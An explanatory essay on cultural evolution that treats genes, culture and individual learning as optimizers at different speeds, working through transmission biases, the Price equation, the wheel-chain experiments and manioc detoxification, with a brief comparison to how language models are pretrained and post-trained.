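# Cultural transmission as an optimizer between genes and individual learning, and what it implies for AI values

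## What are the three levels, and what makes each an optimizer?

Three processes shape human behaviour at very different speeds. Natural selection takes many generations to change the genes that build human bodies and brains. Culture, the stock of skills, beliefs and customs that people pick up from one another, can change within a decade. Each person also learns from experience throughout their life. Dual inheritance theory is the branch of evolutionary science that studies genes and culture as two separate but interacting inheritance systems. It goes by several names, and Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) prefer "gene-culture coevolution" in *Not by Selection Alone*.

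A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their children and that affects how a body grows and works. Most genes come in several versions, called alleles. A person's genetic fitness is how many copies of their genes they can be expected to contribute to later generations, counting effects on relatives where those matter. A man who feeds his sister's children raises his genetic fitness a little, because the children carry copies of some of his genes. Under natural selection, alleles that raise fitness become more common because their carriers leave more descendants.

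Individual learning means changing one's behaviour through one's own trial and error and observation of the world. Social learning means acquiring behaviour or beliefs from other individuals, by imitation, teaching or language. *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) quotes the ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who define culture as any information that people acquire from others of their species and that can affect what they do. A cultural variant is one of several alternatives within a culture, such as a harpoon with a fixed head rather than one whose head comes loose in the animal. The cultural fitness of a variant, or of a person who holds it, is how much influence it has on what later learners acquire. Even a childless hunter has high cultural fitness if every boy in the camp imitates him.

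### Optimizers and loops

An optimizer, in the broad sense, is a process that repeatedly changes something towards a higher score on some measure, whether or not anyone intends it. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system about as broadly, as any physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points and despite disturbances. This definition doesn't require a mind separate from the thing that changes.

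*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is much stricter, counting a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, though the person who designed it was one. A hunter planning a stalk meets the definition easily. Natural selection and culture fit its literal wording poorly because neither explicitly represents an objective, although the paper treats evolution as an optimizer in its main analogy.

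The broad sense of "optimizer" is better for comparing levels, but if the measure is chosen afterwards, almost anything that drifts steadily in one direction will qualify. A comparison therefore needs to name a measure for each level and explain how feedback on that measure reaches the thing that varies.

| | Genes | Culture | Learning in one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Alleles | Cultural variants | A person's own actions and guesses |
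| What lasts | DNA, copied into children | Whatever other people pick up and pass on | Memory and habit, until death |
| How feedback arrives | Some carriers leave more descendants than others | People copy some variants and some models more than others, and alter what they copy | Success and failure, pleasure and pain |
| Length of one round | A generation, 25 years or so | Anything from minutes to a generation | Seconds to seasons |
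| Candidate measure | Genetic fitness | Cultural fitness | Whatever the person finds rewarding |

The culture column is the least certain, because some of culture's feedback is individual learning. People improve what they were taught and then pass on the improved version.

The levels don't nest neatly either. An outer loop is a slow process that shapes a learner, and an inner loop is the faster learning that the learner then does. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the outer loop is evolution, which selects for genetic fitness and produced brains that pursue their own goals. A person who decides not to have children may do well by those goals but very badly by genetic fitness. (Hubinger and colleagues call this an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.) Culture is hard to place in this scheme because it both shapes learners and is made by them. For a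 child it is clearly an outer loop, because the language, tools and taboos were there first. But culture exists only in the learning of many people, each running an inner loop.

### Who learns from whom

Genes pass only from two parents to a child, but culture passes by at least three routes, whose usual names come from the geneticists Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. *COVID-19 vaccination attitudes and uptake* (2024) gives the standard definitions: vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults to younger people, and horizontal transmission among friends, peers and relatives of similar age. Usage varies, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, for instance, counts transmission between peers as "oblique".

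The route of transmission determines whether a habit's spread depends on its carriers having children. A habit that passes only from parent to child will dwindle if it leads people to have fewer children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once people also learn from neighbours and friends, a trait can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who have it. The route also affects how fast information spreads. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017), a review of field studies, reports that parent-to-child learning is more common in stable surroundings, where information need not change quickly, while learning among children of the same generation lets information spread fast.

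How much is transmitted by each route varies with the trait and the society. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (2026) describes an early survey in which Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues put the same questions to biology students, their parents and two friends of each student. Parents' and children's answers correlated at 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics, the two highest figures among the topics. These correlations don't isolate cultural transmission, because parents also pass on genes. Direct observation avoids some of this problem. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* (2026) reports a study in southern Ethiopia in which researchers watched children for two hours at a time and counted each episode of transmission. As the researchers had predicted, children of the Nyangatom, herders with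 an age-based hierarchy, learned more from parents and other adults than children of the egalitarian Koygu hunter-gatherers did.

### Hunting seals

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Netsilik Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic hunted seals in winter at the breathing holes the animals keep open in the sea ice. The ice had to have snow on it, or the seals would hear footsteps. The hunters worked as a team and watched as many holes as they could. Each man broke the icy crust with the end of his harpoon, sniffed to check whether a seal still used the hole, and felt out the chamber below with a long curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He closed most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down stirred, he struck with all his weight. The harpoon's detachable head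 was tied to a line of braided sinew, which he held until the seal tired.

Within one lifetime, a boy learns to hunt by watching and then by doing. *Children and innovation* (2021) discusses the anthropologist Asen Balikci's report that Netsilik children learned entirely by observation and imitation, with no formal teaching. Pearce (2011), in a doctoral thesis, traced the same kind of learning among Inuit men in Ulukhaktok, a settlement of about 400 people further west. The thesis divides learning into eight steps, which start with getting familiar with a task and watching it, continue through helping and working under supervision, and end with experimenting alone and becoming the teacher's equal. Of the men aged 35 to 49, 82% had learned winter seal hunting by doing it, at 14 on average, and they had typically reached the seventh step, experimenting alone. By that step, much of a hunter's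 feedback comes from whether he catches a seal or spends a cold night with nothing to eat.

Across all 83 skills in the study, about seven in ten men in each age group named their father or both parents as their main teacher, with grandfathers next. (Pearce counts learning from grandfathers as vertical transmission, but under the stricter definition it is oblique.) Younger men with a father to teach them had learned 48% of the seal-hunting skills by doing, compared with 19% for those with neither a father nor a grandfather to teach them, though the latter group had only six men.

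Boyd and colleagues think a clever adult could not work it all out alone, and they point to what happened on King William Island, in the heart of Netsilik country. Sea ice trapped John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition there in 1846. The crew had about two years to learn how to live off a coast rich in animals, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dogs, and his whole crew survived. The comparison is a loose experiment, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed while Amundsen's party numbered seven, and scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had weakened the British sailors. Still, the Netsilik had lived there for almost a millennium with the same kind of brain that Franklin's men had.

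They also had a store of techniques, which can be lost. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about forty years afterwards, Boyd and colleagues report, the group could hunt seals for only part of the year. People remembered that kayaks existed but could not build one. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

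Cultural transmission can also produce gains. In West Greenland, hunters who had acquired guns found that they couldn't fire them from a kayak, because the boat veered off before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed, and then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, which was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger men copied the plate anyway, but made it badly and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment. This crucial step, which nobody had planned as an improvement, made the plate work. Over the next fifty years other hunters refined it into the modern kayak keel. Individual trial and error supplied the variations, and copying preserved them beyond the lifetimes of the people who contributed them.

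A culture can lose a skill just as quickly. Among the men aged 18 to 34 in Pearce's sample, only 39% had learned winter seal hunting by doing it, and on average they had reached the fourth step, doing the whole task with someone's help. Snow machines had replaced most dog teams, so there were fewer dogs to feed, the store sold food, and sealskins no longer brought in much money. This all happened within about one generation, far too fast for genes to have played any part.

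The genetic level works on a different timescale. Fumagalli and colleagues (2015), in *Greenlandic Inuit show genetic signatures of diet and climate adaptation*, scanned Inuit genomes for signs of natural selection and found the strongest in a cluster of genes that control how the body makes certain fats. The selected alleles seem to reduce the body's production of long-chain fatty acids, which fish and sea mammals already supply in quantity, as *Precision nutrition across climates* (2025) explains. Zimmer (2015) reported in the *New York Times* that one of these alleles was present in almost every Inuit in the study, compared with about a quarter of Chinese people and 2% of Europeans. The ancestors of Greenlanders and Han Chinese separated roughly 20,000 years ago, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Human genes adapted to life in the Arctic*, so the comparison covers some 800 generations.

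Seal hunting may not have caused the genetic change. Earlier work cited in *Signatures of natural selection may indicate a genetic basis* (2025) places the selection in a common ancestor of Inuit and Native Americans, which would make it older than the Netsilik way of hunting. Genes gave the hunter a body that copes with the diet and a brain that can learn, but no instructions for a harpoon. The hunter learned the method from other hunters and became skilled at it through practice.

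### How the theory developed

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973. According to Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024) in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, public claims that genes fix intelligence had provoked the two geneticists into working out what culture contributes to the similarity between relatives. One model described a trait that children take partly from a parent and partly from the group at large. The other separated genetic from cultural inheritance within the family and calculated how similar parents and children, or siblings, should be under each.

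Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, turned this into a general theory of transmission routes. One of its cases was the fall in Italian family size from about five children to two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they used algebra to show that small families could not have become the norm if women had simply adopted the most common preference around them. Women had to be willing to adopt the new preference when only a few people near them held it.

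In the same year Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson published *Genes, Mind, and Culture*, which started instead from a theory of how genes shape mental development. Inherited biases, which they named epigenetic rules, make a growing mind more likely to adopt some cultural variants than others. Genes thus keep culture on a leash, in Wilson's phrase, while culture in turn changes which of those biases natural selection favors.

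Boyd and Richerson were wary of assuming in advance how genes and culture are related. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (2024) quotes their early aim of studying "the simplest possible mathematical models of the interaction of culture and genes". Their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, added the psychology of the learner, and Fogarty and colleagues single out two of its ideas. Guided variation is change that occurs because people modify what they learned before passing it on, as the Greenland hunters did with the keel. Biased transmission is change that occurs because learners prefer to copy some variants or some people, as when the younger men imitated Reimer rather than somebody less admired. These two ideas let the models describe culture changing in a particular direction, whereas earlier models had mostly described how it passes from person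 to person.

### Pretraining and post-training

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, also learn in stages. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more probable next time. Much of that text is ordinary human writing, so the model learns a lot of what people know and believe as well as grammar.

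Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and collect ratings of its attempts from people or other AI models. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

The human case interests AI researchers because most analogies between evolution and AI training, including the one by Hubinger and colleagues, have only two levels, an outer process and the learner it produces. Neither level corresponds to anything like the accumulated knowledge that the Netsilik had and Franklin's crew lacked.

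## How does copying change what a population does?

Suppose 40% of the hunters in a camp use harpoons with loose heads, and every boy copies one hunter picked at random. In the next generation, the figure will again be about 40%. Random copying preserves the existing mix of habits, so the mix changes only if something else happens too. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book groups these other causes of change into a handful of forces, most of which can be included in a one-line formula for how much a population changes in one round of learning.

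### Improving a skill before passing it on

Guided variation is the simplest force. Say that hunters differ in how long a line they tie to the harpoon. A young man copies somebody's line, adjusts it over several winters, and the next boys copy the adjusted version. The average length then changes by

a(H − mean)

where "mean" is the average length now, H is the length that hunters would settle on if they could experiment for as long as they liked, and a is the share of the remaining gap that one lifetime of trial and error closes. With a mean of 10 metres, an H of 20 and an a of 0.2, the average goes to 12 metres, then 13.6, then 14.9.

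Even very weak learners make progress this way. If a is only 0.05, no hunter closes more than a twentieth of the gap he inherits, yet after 20 generations the group has closed 64% of the original gap. But H is the length learners drift towards, which may not be the length that catches the most seals. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) claims only that intention and intelligence produce variants that spread better, on average, than chance alterations would.

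### Preferring some variants

Biased transmission changes a population even if nobody improves anything. Under content bias, learners prefer a variant for its own qualities, perhaps because it works better or is easier to remember. Let p be the share of people who have the favoured one of two variants, and let each learner look at two people chosen at random. If the two agree, the learner copies them. If they differ, the learner picks the favoured variant with probability (1 + B)/2, so that B is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who always picks it. The share in the next round, p', is then

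p' = p + Bp(1 − p)

With B at 0.2, a variant held by 1% of people gains 0.2 percentage points in a round. At 50% it gains 5 points, and at 99% it gains 0.2 again. The variant's share therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

The slow start and finish come from p(1 − p), which measures how much variety there is to choose from. It is highest when the population is evenly split and falls to zero when everyone does the same thing. Content bias therefore stops once variety runs out, and it can't begin until somebody has the better variant. Guided variation has no such term, so it can work without variety. If every hunter in the camp ties a 10-metre line, each can still find out that it is too short.

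Copying can make a behavior common in a population whose members would rarely invent it. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a string-pulling technique spread from one bumblebee that knew it to most of the foragers in the colony, although virtually no bee could discover the technique alone.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, put both processes into one simulation. Each simulated person has a score between 0 and 100, and the population starts at around 10. In every round, newcomers replace everybody. Each newcomer copies either the highest score from the previous round or the score of somebody chosen at random, then alters it slightly. The alterations are either random errors or tend upwards, as in guided variation. Selective copying and upward-tending alterations were each enough to take the population to the top of the scale. Without random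 errors to supply new scores, though, selective copying would have stopped at the best score in the starting population. It also worked better in larger populations, where a lucky error is more likely.

### Following the majority

Conformist bias is a tendency to copy the majority more often than one would by copying people at random. If 70% of people eat with chopsticks, someone who copies a random person has a 70% chance of using them too, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term only when a learner's chance is higher than 70%.

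For the formula, let each learner look at three people. Someone who sees two with chopsticks and one with a fork, and copies at random, takes up chopsticks two times in three. A conformist does so with probability (2 + D)/3, where D is 0 for no bias and 1 for always siding with the two. This gives

p' = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative when p is below one half and positive above it, so conformity makes common variants more common and rare ones rarer. With D at 0.3, a variant at 40% changes by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.0144, falling to about 38.6%. One at 60% rises to about 61.4%. After 13 rounds, the first variant is at 9% and the second is at 91%. Two groups that start out fairly similar therefore end up with opposite customs, even if neither custom is better.

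Conformity also makes it harder for inventions to spread. If both biases act together, a favoured variant spreads only when B is greater than D(1 − 2p). With B at 0.2 and D at 0.3, it must reach about 17% of the population before it can spread further. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman encountered the same problem when studying small families in Italy.

### Preferring some people

Learners with a success bias copy people who do well, and those with a prestige bias copy people whom others admire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richerson and Boyd argue for both on the grounds that it is much easier to find out who is successful than to find out how to succeed. For example, a boy can see which hunter comes home with a seal, but he can't easily tell which of the many things a good hunter does lead to the catch.

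Learners who copy prestigious people pick up their irrelevant habits along with the useful ones. Suppose that in a group of 20 hunters, the best two each attract five times as many imitators as each of the other 18. If only those two wear a certain amulet, the share of hunters wearing it rises from 10% to 36% in one round of copying, whether or not it helps with hunting. The size of the change depends on how closely the habit is associated with prestige. Once everybody wears the amulet, this kind of copying can't spread it any further.

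### Deaths, births and luck

Natural selection can act on cultural variants too. A hunter whose method takes him onto thin ice may drown before anybody learns it from him, and nobody needs to have judged the method. If children learn only from their parents, the formula is

p' = p + p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)/W

where w₁ is the number of children that people with the first variant raise on average, w₂ is the number for people with the second, and W is the average for everyone. It has the same shape as content bias, with relative family size in place of B. If the two halves of a population raise 2.2 and 2.0 children, the first variant gains about 2.4 points in a generation. Preferences can act many times within that generation, so they will often outrun births and deaths.

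Darwin already combined imitation with natural selection. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a clever member of a tribe invents a new snare, and the others copy it out of self-interest. If the invention matters enough, natural selection favours the tribe, which grows and displaces its neighbours.

Random drift is directionless change caused by luck in who copies whom. Its typical size in one round is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the variant's share of the population and n is the number of learners. For a variant at 40%, that is about 10 points either way in a group of 25 people and 1 point in a group of 2,500. In the smaller group, drift is typically much larger than the 1.4-point push from conformity. Without any other force, drift eventually removes one of the two variants, and a variant at 40% has a 40% chance of being the one that remains. The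 Polar Inuit's loss of kayaks after an epidemic was an extreme case of losing a variant by chance.

### Do people copy this way?

In simple models, random copying stops being advantageous once it becomes common (van der Post, Franz and Laland, 2016, *Skill learning and the evolution of social learning mechanisms*), so theorists have a reason to expect people to copy selectively.

The evidence is better for prestige than for conformity. From fieldwork in Fiji, Henrich and Broesch concluded that people seen as good at growing yams are also asked for advice about fishing, so their prestige carries over to a skill they haven't shown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as support for a general prestige bias. Mesoudi cites another field study, in which women learned food taboos for pregnancy mainly from their mothers and from prestigious older women. Mesoudi also cites an analysis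 of recorded Go games, which found that opening moves spread because players copied successful players.

Experiments on "overimitation" test whether people copy steps that serve no purpose. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, a teaching page built around a chapter by the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich, describes the usual design. A participant watches somebody open a puzzle box by pushing, pulling and tapping it, though some of the steps plainly do nothing to get the reward out. Children and adults copy those steps anyway, even when they are alone, when they think the experiment is over, or when the experimenter has told them to leave the useless steps out. They copy more of them from an older, more prestigious demonstrator. If the box is puzzling enough, the tendency grows with age, which is evidence against the view that it is just childish confusion.

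Conformity is harder to establish because random copying also reproduces majorities, so a researcher has to show that learners adopt the common variant more often than its frequency predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Corriveau found that young children are selective about whom they learn from and prefer people who go along with the group. This finding offers some support for conformist bias, but the philosopher Tim Lewens thinks both the theory and the evidence for it are weaker than they first appear.

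A trend in a whole population is poor evidence for any particular force. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman examined 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world and found that cooks in hotter climates use more spices, especially those that kill the most bacteria. They speculated that people had imitated healthier and more successful families. But cooks may have liked the taste, or families that ate unspiced meat may have lost more children. Mesoudi makes the same complaint about a study that attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to "selection". The study showed that the regular forms had become more common, which would also happen if speakers kept regularising verbs as they learned them.

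### The wheel experiment

Laboratory experiments with chains of people leave fewer possibilities open. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that slid along it. Two things determine the wheel's speed: weights closer to the axle make it easier to set spinning, and a higher starting centre of mass gives it a better initial push.

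The students were arranged in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts and then gave the settings and speeds of the last two to the next student in the chain. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did. After the five attempts, every student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The wheels' average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, where the maximum possible was about 154. The students' understanding did not improve, and their average score on the ten pairs was 4.6 at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end.

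In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels got faster at about the same rate, and most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 6 received one that covered both factors, 32 received one that covered a single factor, and 18 received something irrelevant. Inheriting a theory narrowed what students tried. Those who read that the weights should sit close to the axle built compact, balanced wheels, and they learned more about that factor but ended up knowing less about the other.

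This is good evidence that a technique can improve faster than people's ability to explain it, but not that the changes were blind. Students tended to put the weight in the upper part of the wheel on the side facing down the track, which is roughly where it should go, so they had useful hunches from the beginning. The experiment also had no group of people who worked alone for 25 attempts, so it can't show how much the chain added to plain practice.

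François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon objected to the test of understanding. Students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was always wrong. The group's paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that a student who assumed the three answers were equally common would get about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. This lowers scores in every generation and makes real learning harder to detect. The group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two 24-question tests without the "no difference" option, and found that understanding rose along the chains as the wheel's speed did.

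A third run, in Gothenburg, complicates both results. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) tested 90 people in 18 chains. They too dropped the "no difference" option, but scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. So the faulty option probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement between Lille, where Derex's students came from, and Lyon. But the written theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

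They may be right about the test, but each person had read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so a better theory late in the chain could be partly copied. The Gothenburg team also had six chains pass on their two best wheels instead of their last two, which should help if success bias drives the improvement. It made no clear difference, though six chains are too few to settle much.

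Supporters of causal reasoning also argue more generally that if people reason about objects in similar ways, their alterations will tend to point in the same direction, which is guided variation again. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, offer this as an alternative to blind copying plus the retention of lucky changes. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* draws a similar lesson from a basket-making experiment in which people with no training could plan a working basket and refine it over later attempts. The paper accepts that such reverse engineering becomes implausible once an object is hard enough to figure out. By contrast, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of cultural evolution experiments, concludes that selective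 copying of successful solutions is enough for improvement to accumulate. These conclusions can both be true, since people might usually rely on understanding even if improvement can accumulate without it.

### Taking the cyanide out of manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is the favourite real-world example in this dispute. It is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil, but its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Eating them raw makes people ill at once, and eating them badly processed for years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs.

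The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash manioc roots, then separate them into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. In a chapter presented on a University of Notre Dame page, Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother tried to improve the process. She would notice that boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents stomach trouble, and would sensibly drop the other steps. Her family would seem fine for years and then develop chronic poisoning. The purpose of the later steps is hard to see, and Henrich thinks people keep them because evolution has inclined humans to trust inherited practice over their own judgement.

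Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, have a simpler explanation. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step is only waiting, and they wrote to Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relies on, to ask whether it changes the taste. Dufour replied that it does, because the mash ferments and the bread comes out more like sourdough. She added that people comment on how well a woman's bread turns out.

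If that is the reason, content bias is at work, because people choose better bread, which happens to be safer. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may have come to like the sour taste because they grew up with it, in which case conformity could have sustained the practice of waiting at first. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer.

Amazonian growers know about the poison. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a chapter on Tukanoan farming, finds that the more toxic plants yield more and that women choose varieties mainly by the food they intend to make. In Peru, according to a field researcher writing in The Conversation, growers keep more than 70 varieties. Some need long shredding and rinsing while others only need cooking, so people have to know which is which.

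No one had to invent the whole procedure at once, either. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, assembled rough figures for four common steps. Peeling removes about half the cyanide, 25 minutes of boiling removes about 45% of what is left at that point, and a day's soaking about 31%. Grating does nothing by itself, but they assume that it raises the effect of soaking to 41%. Together, the four steps remove about 84%. A community could adopt them in 24 orders. Every addition helps in the 12 orders where soaking is adopted before grating, but in the rest, grating is extra work with no benefit until people also start soaking. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a community could reach the full procedure through small improvements, provided that people can detect each one. Henrich doubts that they can when the damage is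 slow.

An outbreak of paralysis in 1981 supports both sides. A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the physician Hans Rosling's account of it. Everyone in the area had always known that manioc needs three days of processing. After a bad harvest, farmers sold their processed manioc at high prices, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. So people could break the rule knowingly, but it took a doctor's investigation to connect the paralysis with the food.

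Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has only copied a technique will do well while the situation stays the same, but will struggle to adapt it to new materials or a new place. A woman who moves somewhere with little water can only guess which washing to skip unless she knows which one removes the poison.

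## Does culture optimize anything?

The songs of a village might get simpler over a century because people prefer to learn simple songs, or because people forget the hard parts of whatever they learn. Simple songs outcompete complex ones only in the first case. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates these two kinds of change. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, proposed using it to define terms such as "fitness" and "selection" in culture, because researchers had no agreed definitions.

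Give every singer a score z for how complex their songs are, and let w be the number of people who learn from that singer. From one generation to the next, the average score changes by

cov(w, z)/W + E(wΔz)/W

where W is the average number of learners per singer. The first part is the selection term. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is positive if singers with complex songs tend to attract more learners, negative if they tend to attract fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. The second part is the transmission term. Δz is how far a singer's learners end up above or below that singer, and E is an average over all the singers. The whole term is therefore the average gap between learner and teacher, with popular teachers counting for more.

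Suppose three singers have song complexity scores of 1, 2 and 3 and attract 1, 1 and 4 learners. The average score is 2. If all six learners copied perfectly, one would score 1, one would score 2 and four would score 3, so selection would raise the average by 0.5, to 2.5. The formula gives the same answer. The average of w times z is 5, and subtracting the product of the two averages (2 × 2) leaves a covariance of 1. Dividing that by W, which is 2, gives 0.5. But if the learners forget things and their songs fall short of their teachers' by 0.8 on average, the new average is 1.7. Songs have then become simpler by 0.3, even though the singer with the most complex songs taught four of the six learners.

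The equation holds for any population, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It can't predict the next generation, because different singers may be popular then. It is useful for classifying the causes of change. Preferences for certain variants, certain people or the majority all count towards selection, while guided variation counts towards transmission.

### Three ways for songs to get simpler

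Nettle (2020) used simulations in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* to show how easily the two terms can be confused. Each simulation had 1,000 singers and ran for 20 generations, and every new singer learned from five singers in the previous generation. The trait was the entropy of a singer's songs, which is how hard it is to predict the next note. A song with few different notes and many repeated phrases has low entropy and is easy to learn.

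Song entropy fell in all three simulations, and the graphs look almost identical, but the causes differed. In the first, singers with low-entropy songs attracted more learners, and learners on average reproduced what they heard, so selection lowered entropy. In the second, learners chose their five singers at random but tended to forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable, so entropy fell without selection. In the third, difficult songs brought prestige, and the singers who performed them attracted the most learners. Selection favoured high entropy in every generation, but learners lost more entropy than selection added.

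A trend towards songs that suit human memory is therefore no better evidence of selection than the spread of regular past-tense verbs. Darwin attributed the success of certain word forms to selection, but Nettle thinks he may have been wrong. To test for selection, a researcher would need to know who learned from whom, which is much harder to establish than parentage.

Biologists can usually ignore this problem because the transmission term for genes is close to zero. Cells copy DNA very accurately, whatever the sequence does. When a body makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of being included. Mutations don't systematically occur where they would be useful. There are exceptions, but when an animal's body becomes more streamlined over many generations, selection is the only plausible cause.

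People have no such machinery for songs. A learner hears a performance, works out what matters in it, remembers some of that and later produces a new performance. Attention, memory and taste affect the result in similar ways for most people. People also usually copy a song for some purpose, such as impressing their friends, and may change the song to suit that purpose.

A few experiments have isolated one or other of the two terms. Nettle describes one in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes, and another in which people passed rhythms along a chain with no choice of whom to learn from. The tunes and the rhythms both moved towards features common in real music. A third experiment, with urban legends, measured the two terms separately and found that people favoured disgusting content both when retelling stories and when choosing which to read.

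Nettle suspects that transmission usually shapes culture more than selection does. In many chain experiments each participant has exactly one learner, which rules out selection, yet regular grammar and familiar rhythms still emerge within a few rounds. These experiments show what transmission can do alone, but they don't measure how much it contributes outside the laboratory, where people can choose whom to listen to.

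### Attractors

Researchers such as Alex Mesoudi and Joseph Henrich treat culture as a Darwinian system, in which traits vary, people inherit them by learning, and some leave more copies than others. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his collaborators think this gives copying too large a role. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, point out that a student taking notes will correct a lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking. If learners all tend to reconstruct what they receive in the same way, a population will converge on certain forms, called attractors, even if nobody copies accurately.

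The word "red" is one example. A child hears people call many different shades red, but human colour vision makes one region of the spectrum stand out, and the child's idea of a typical red moves towards it. The meaning stays stable because each new speaker corrects it in the same direction. Human colour vision doesn't make a region stand out in this way for "indigo", and people's ideas of it vary much more.

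They also give a made-up numerical example. English speakers borrow the Latin word "data", and at first nearly everyone says "dar-ta". Each utterance of either pronunciation leads to five more of the same. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four utterances of "day-ta", because learners fit the word to English sounds, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 of "dar-ta". If one utterance in a thousand is "day-ta" at the start, its share settles at 86% after 40 rounds. In terms of the Price equation, "dar-ta" is the fitter pronunciation throughout, with 9 successors per utterance against 5.1, but it becomes the less common one because four of those nine are "day-ta".

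Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, took the idea further. In a simulation, they scattered 100 items at random over a square, whose two dimensions might stand for the length and width of an arrowhead. In each round, every new item started at the position of a randomly chosen old one and moved some distance, more often towards the centre than away from it. A stable tradition formed around the centre, although no item was a faithful copy and none was more likely than another to have successors. The pull towards the centre was built into the model, so the result shows that traditions can form this way but not that any particular one did.

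Attraction also differs from Boyd and Richerson's guided variation because the favoured form need not be an improvement. For example, Hawaiian speakers turn "t", "d", "s" and "g" into "k" when they borrow English words, which makes the words easier for them to say but not more useful.

The Darwinian side replies first that it already studies such changes. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) cites an experiment by Mesoudi and Andrew Whiten in which people passed descriptions of everyday events along a chain. Details such as opening the door and taking a seat turned into "he went to a restaurant", a phrase that wasn't in the original. The second reply is that populations can be more accurate than their members. Someone who learns a song from five people can average out their mistakes, and if the mistakes are random and independent, the typical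 error falls by more than half. This is a good answer to careless copying, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all five make in the same direction.

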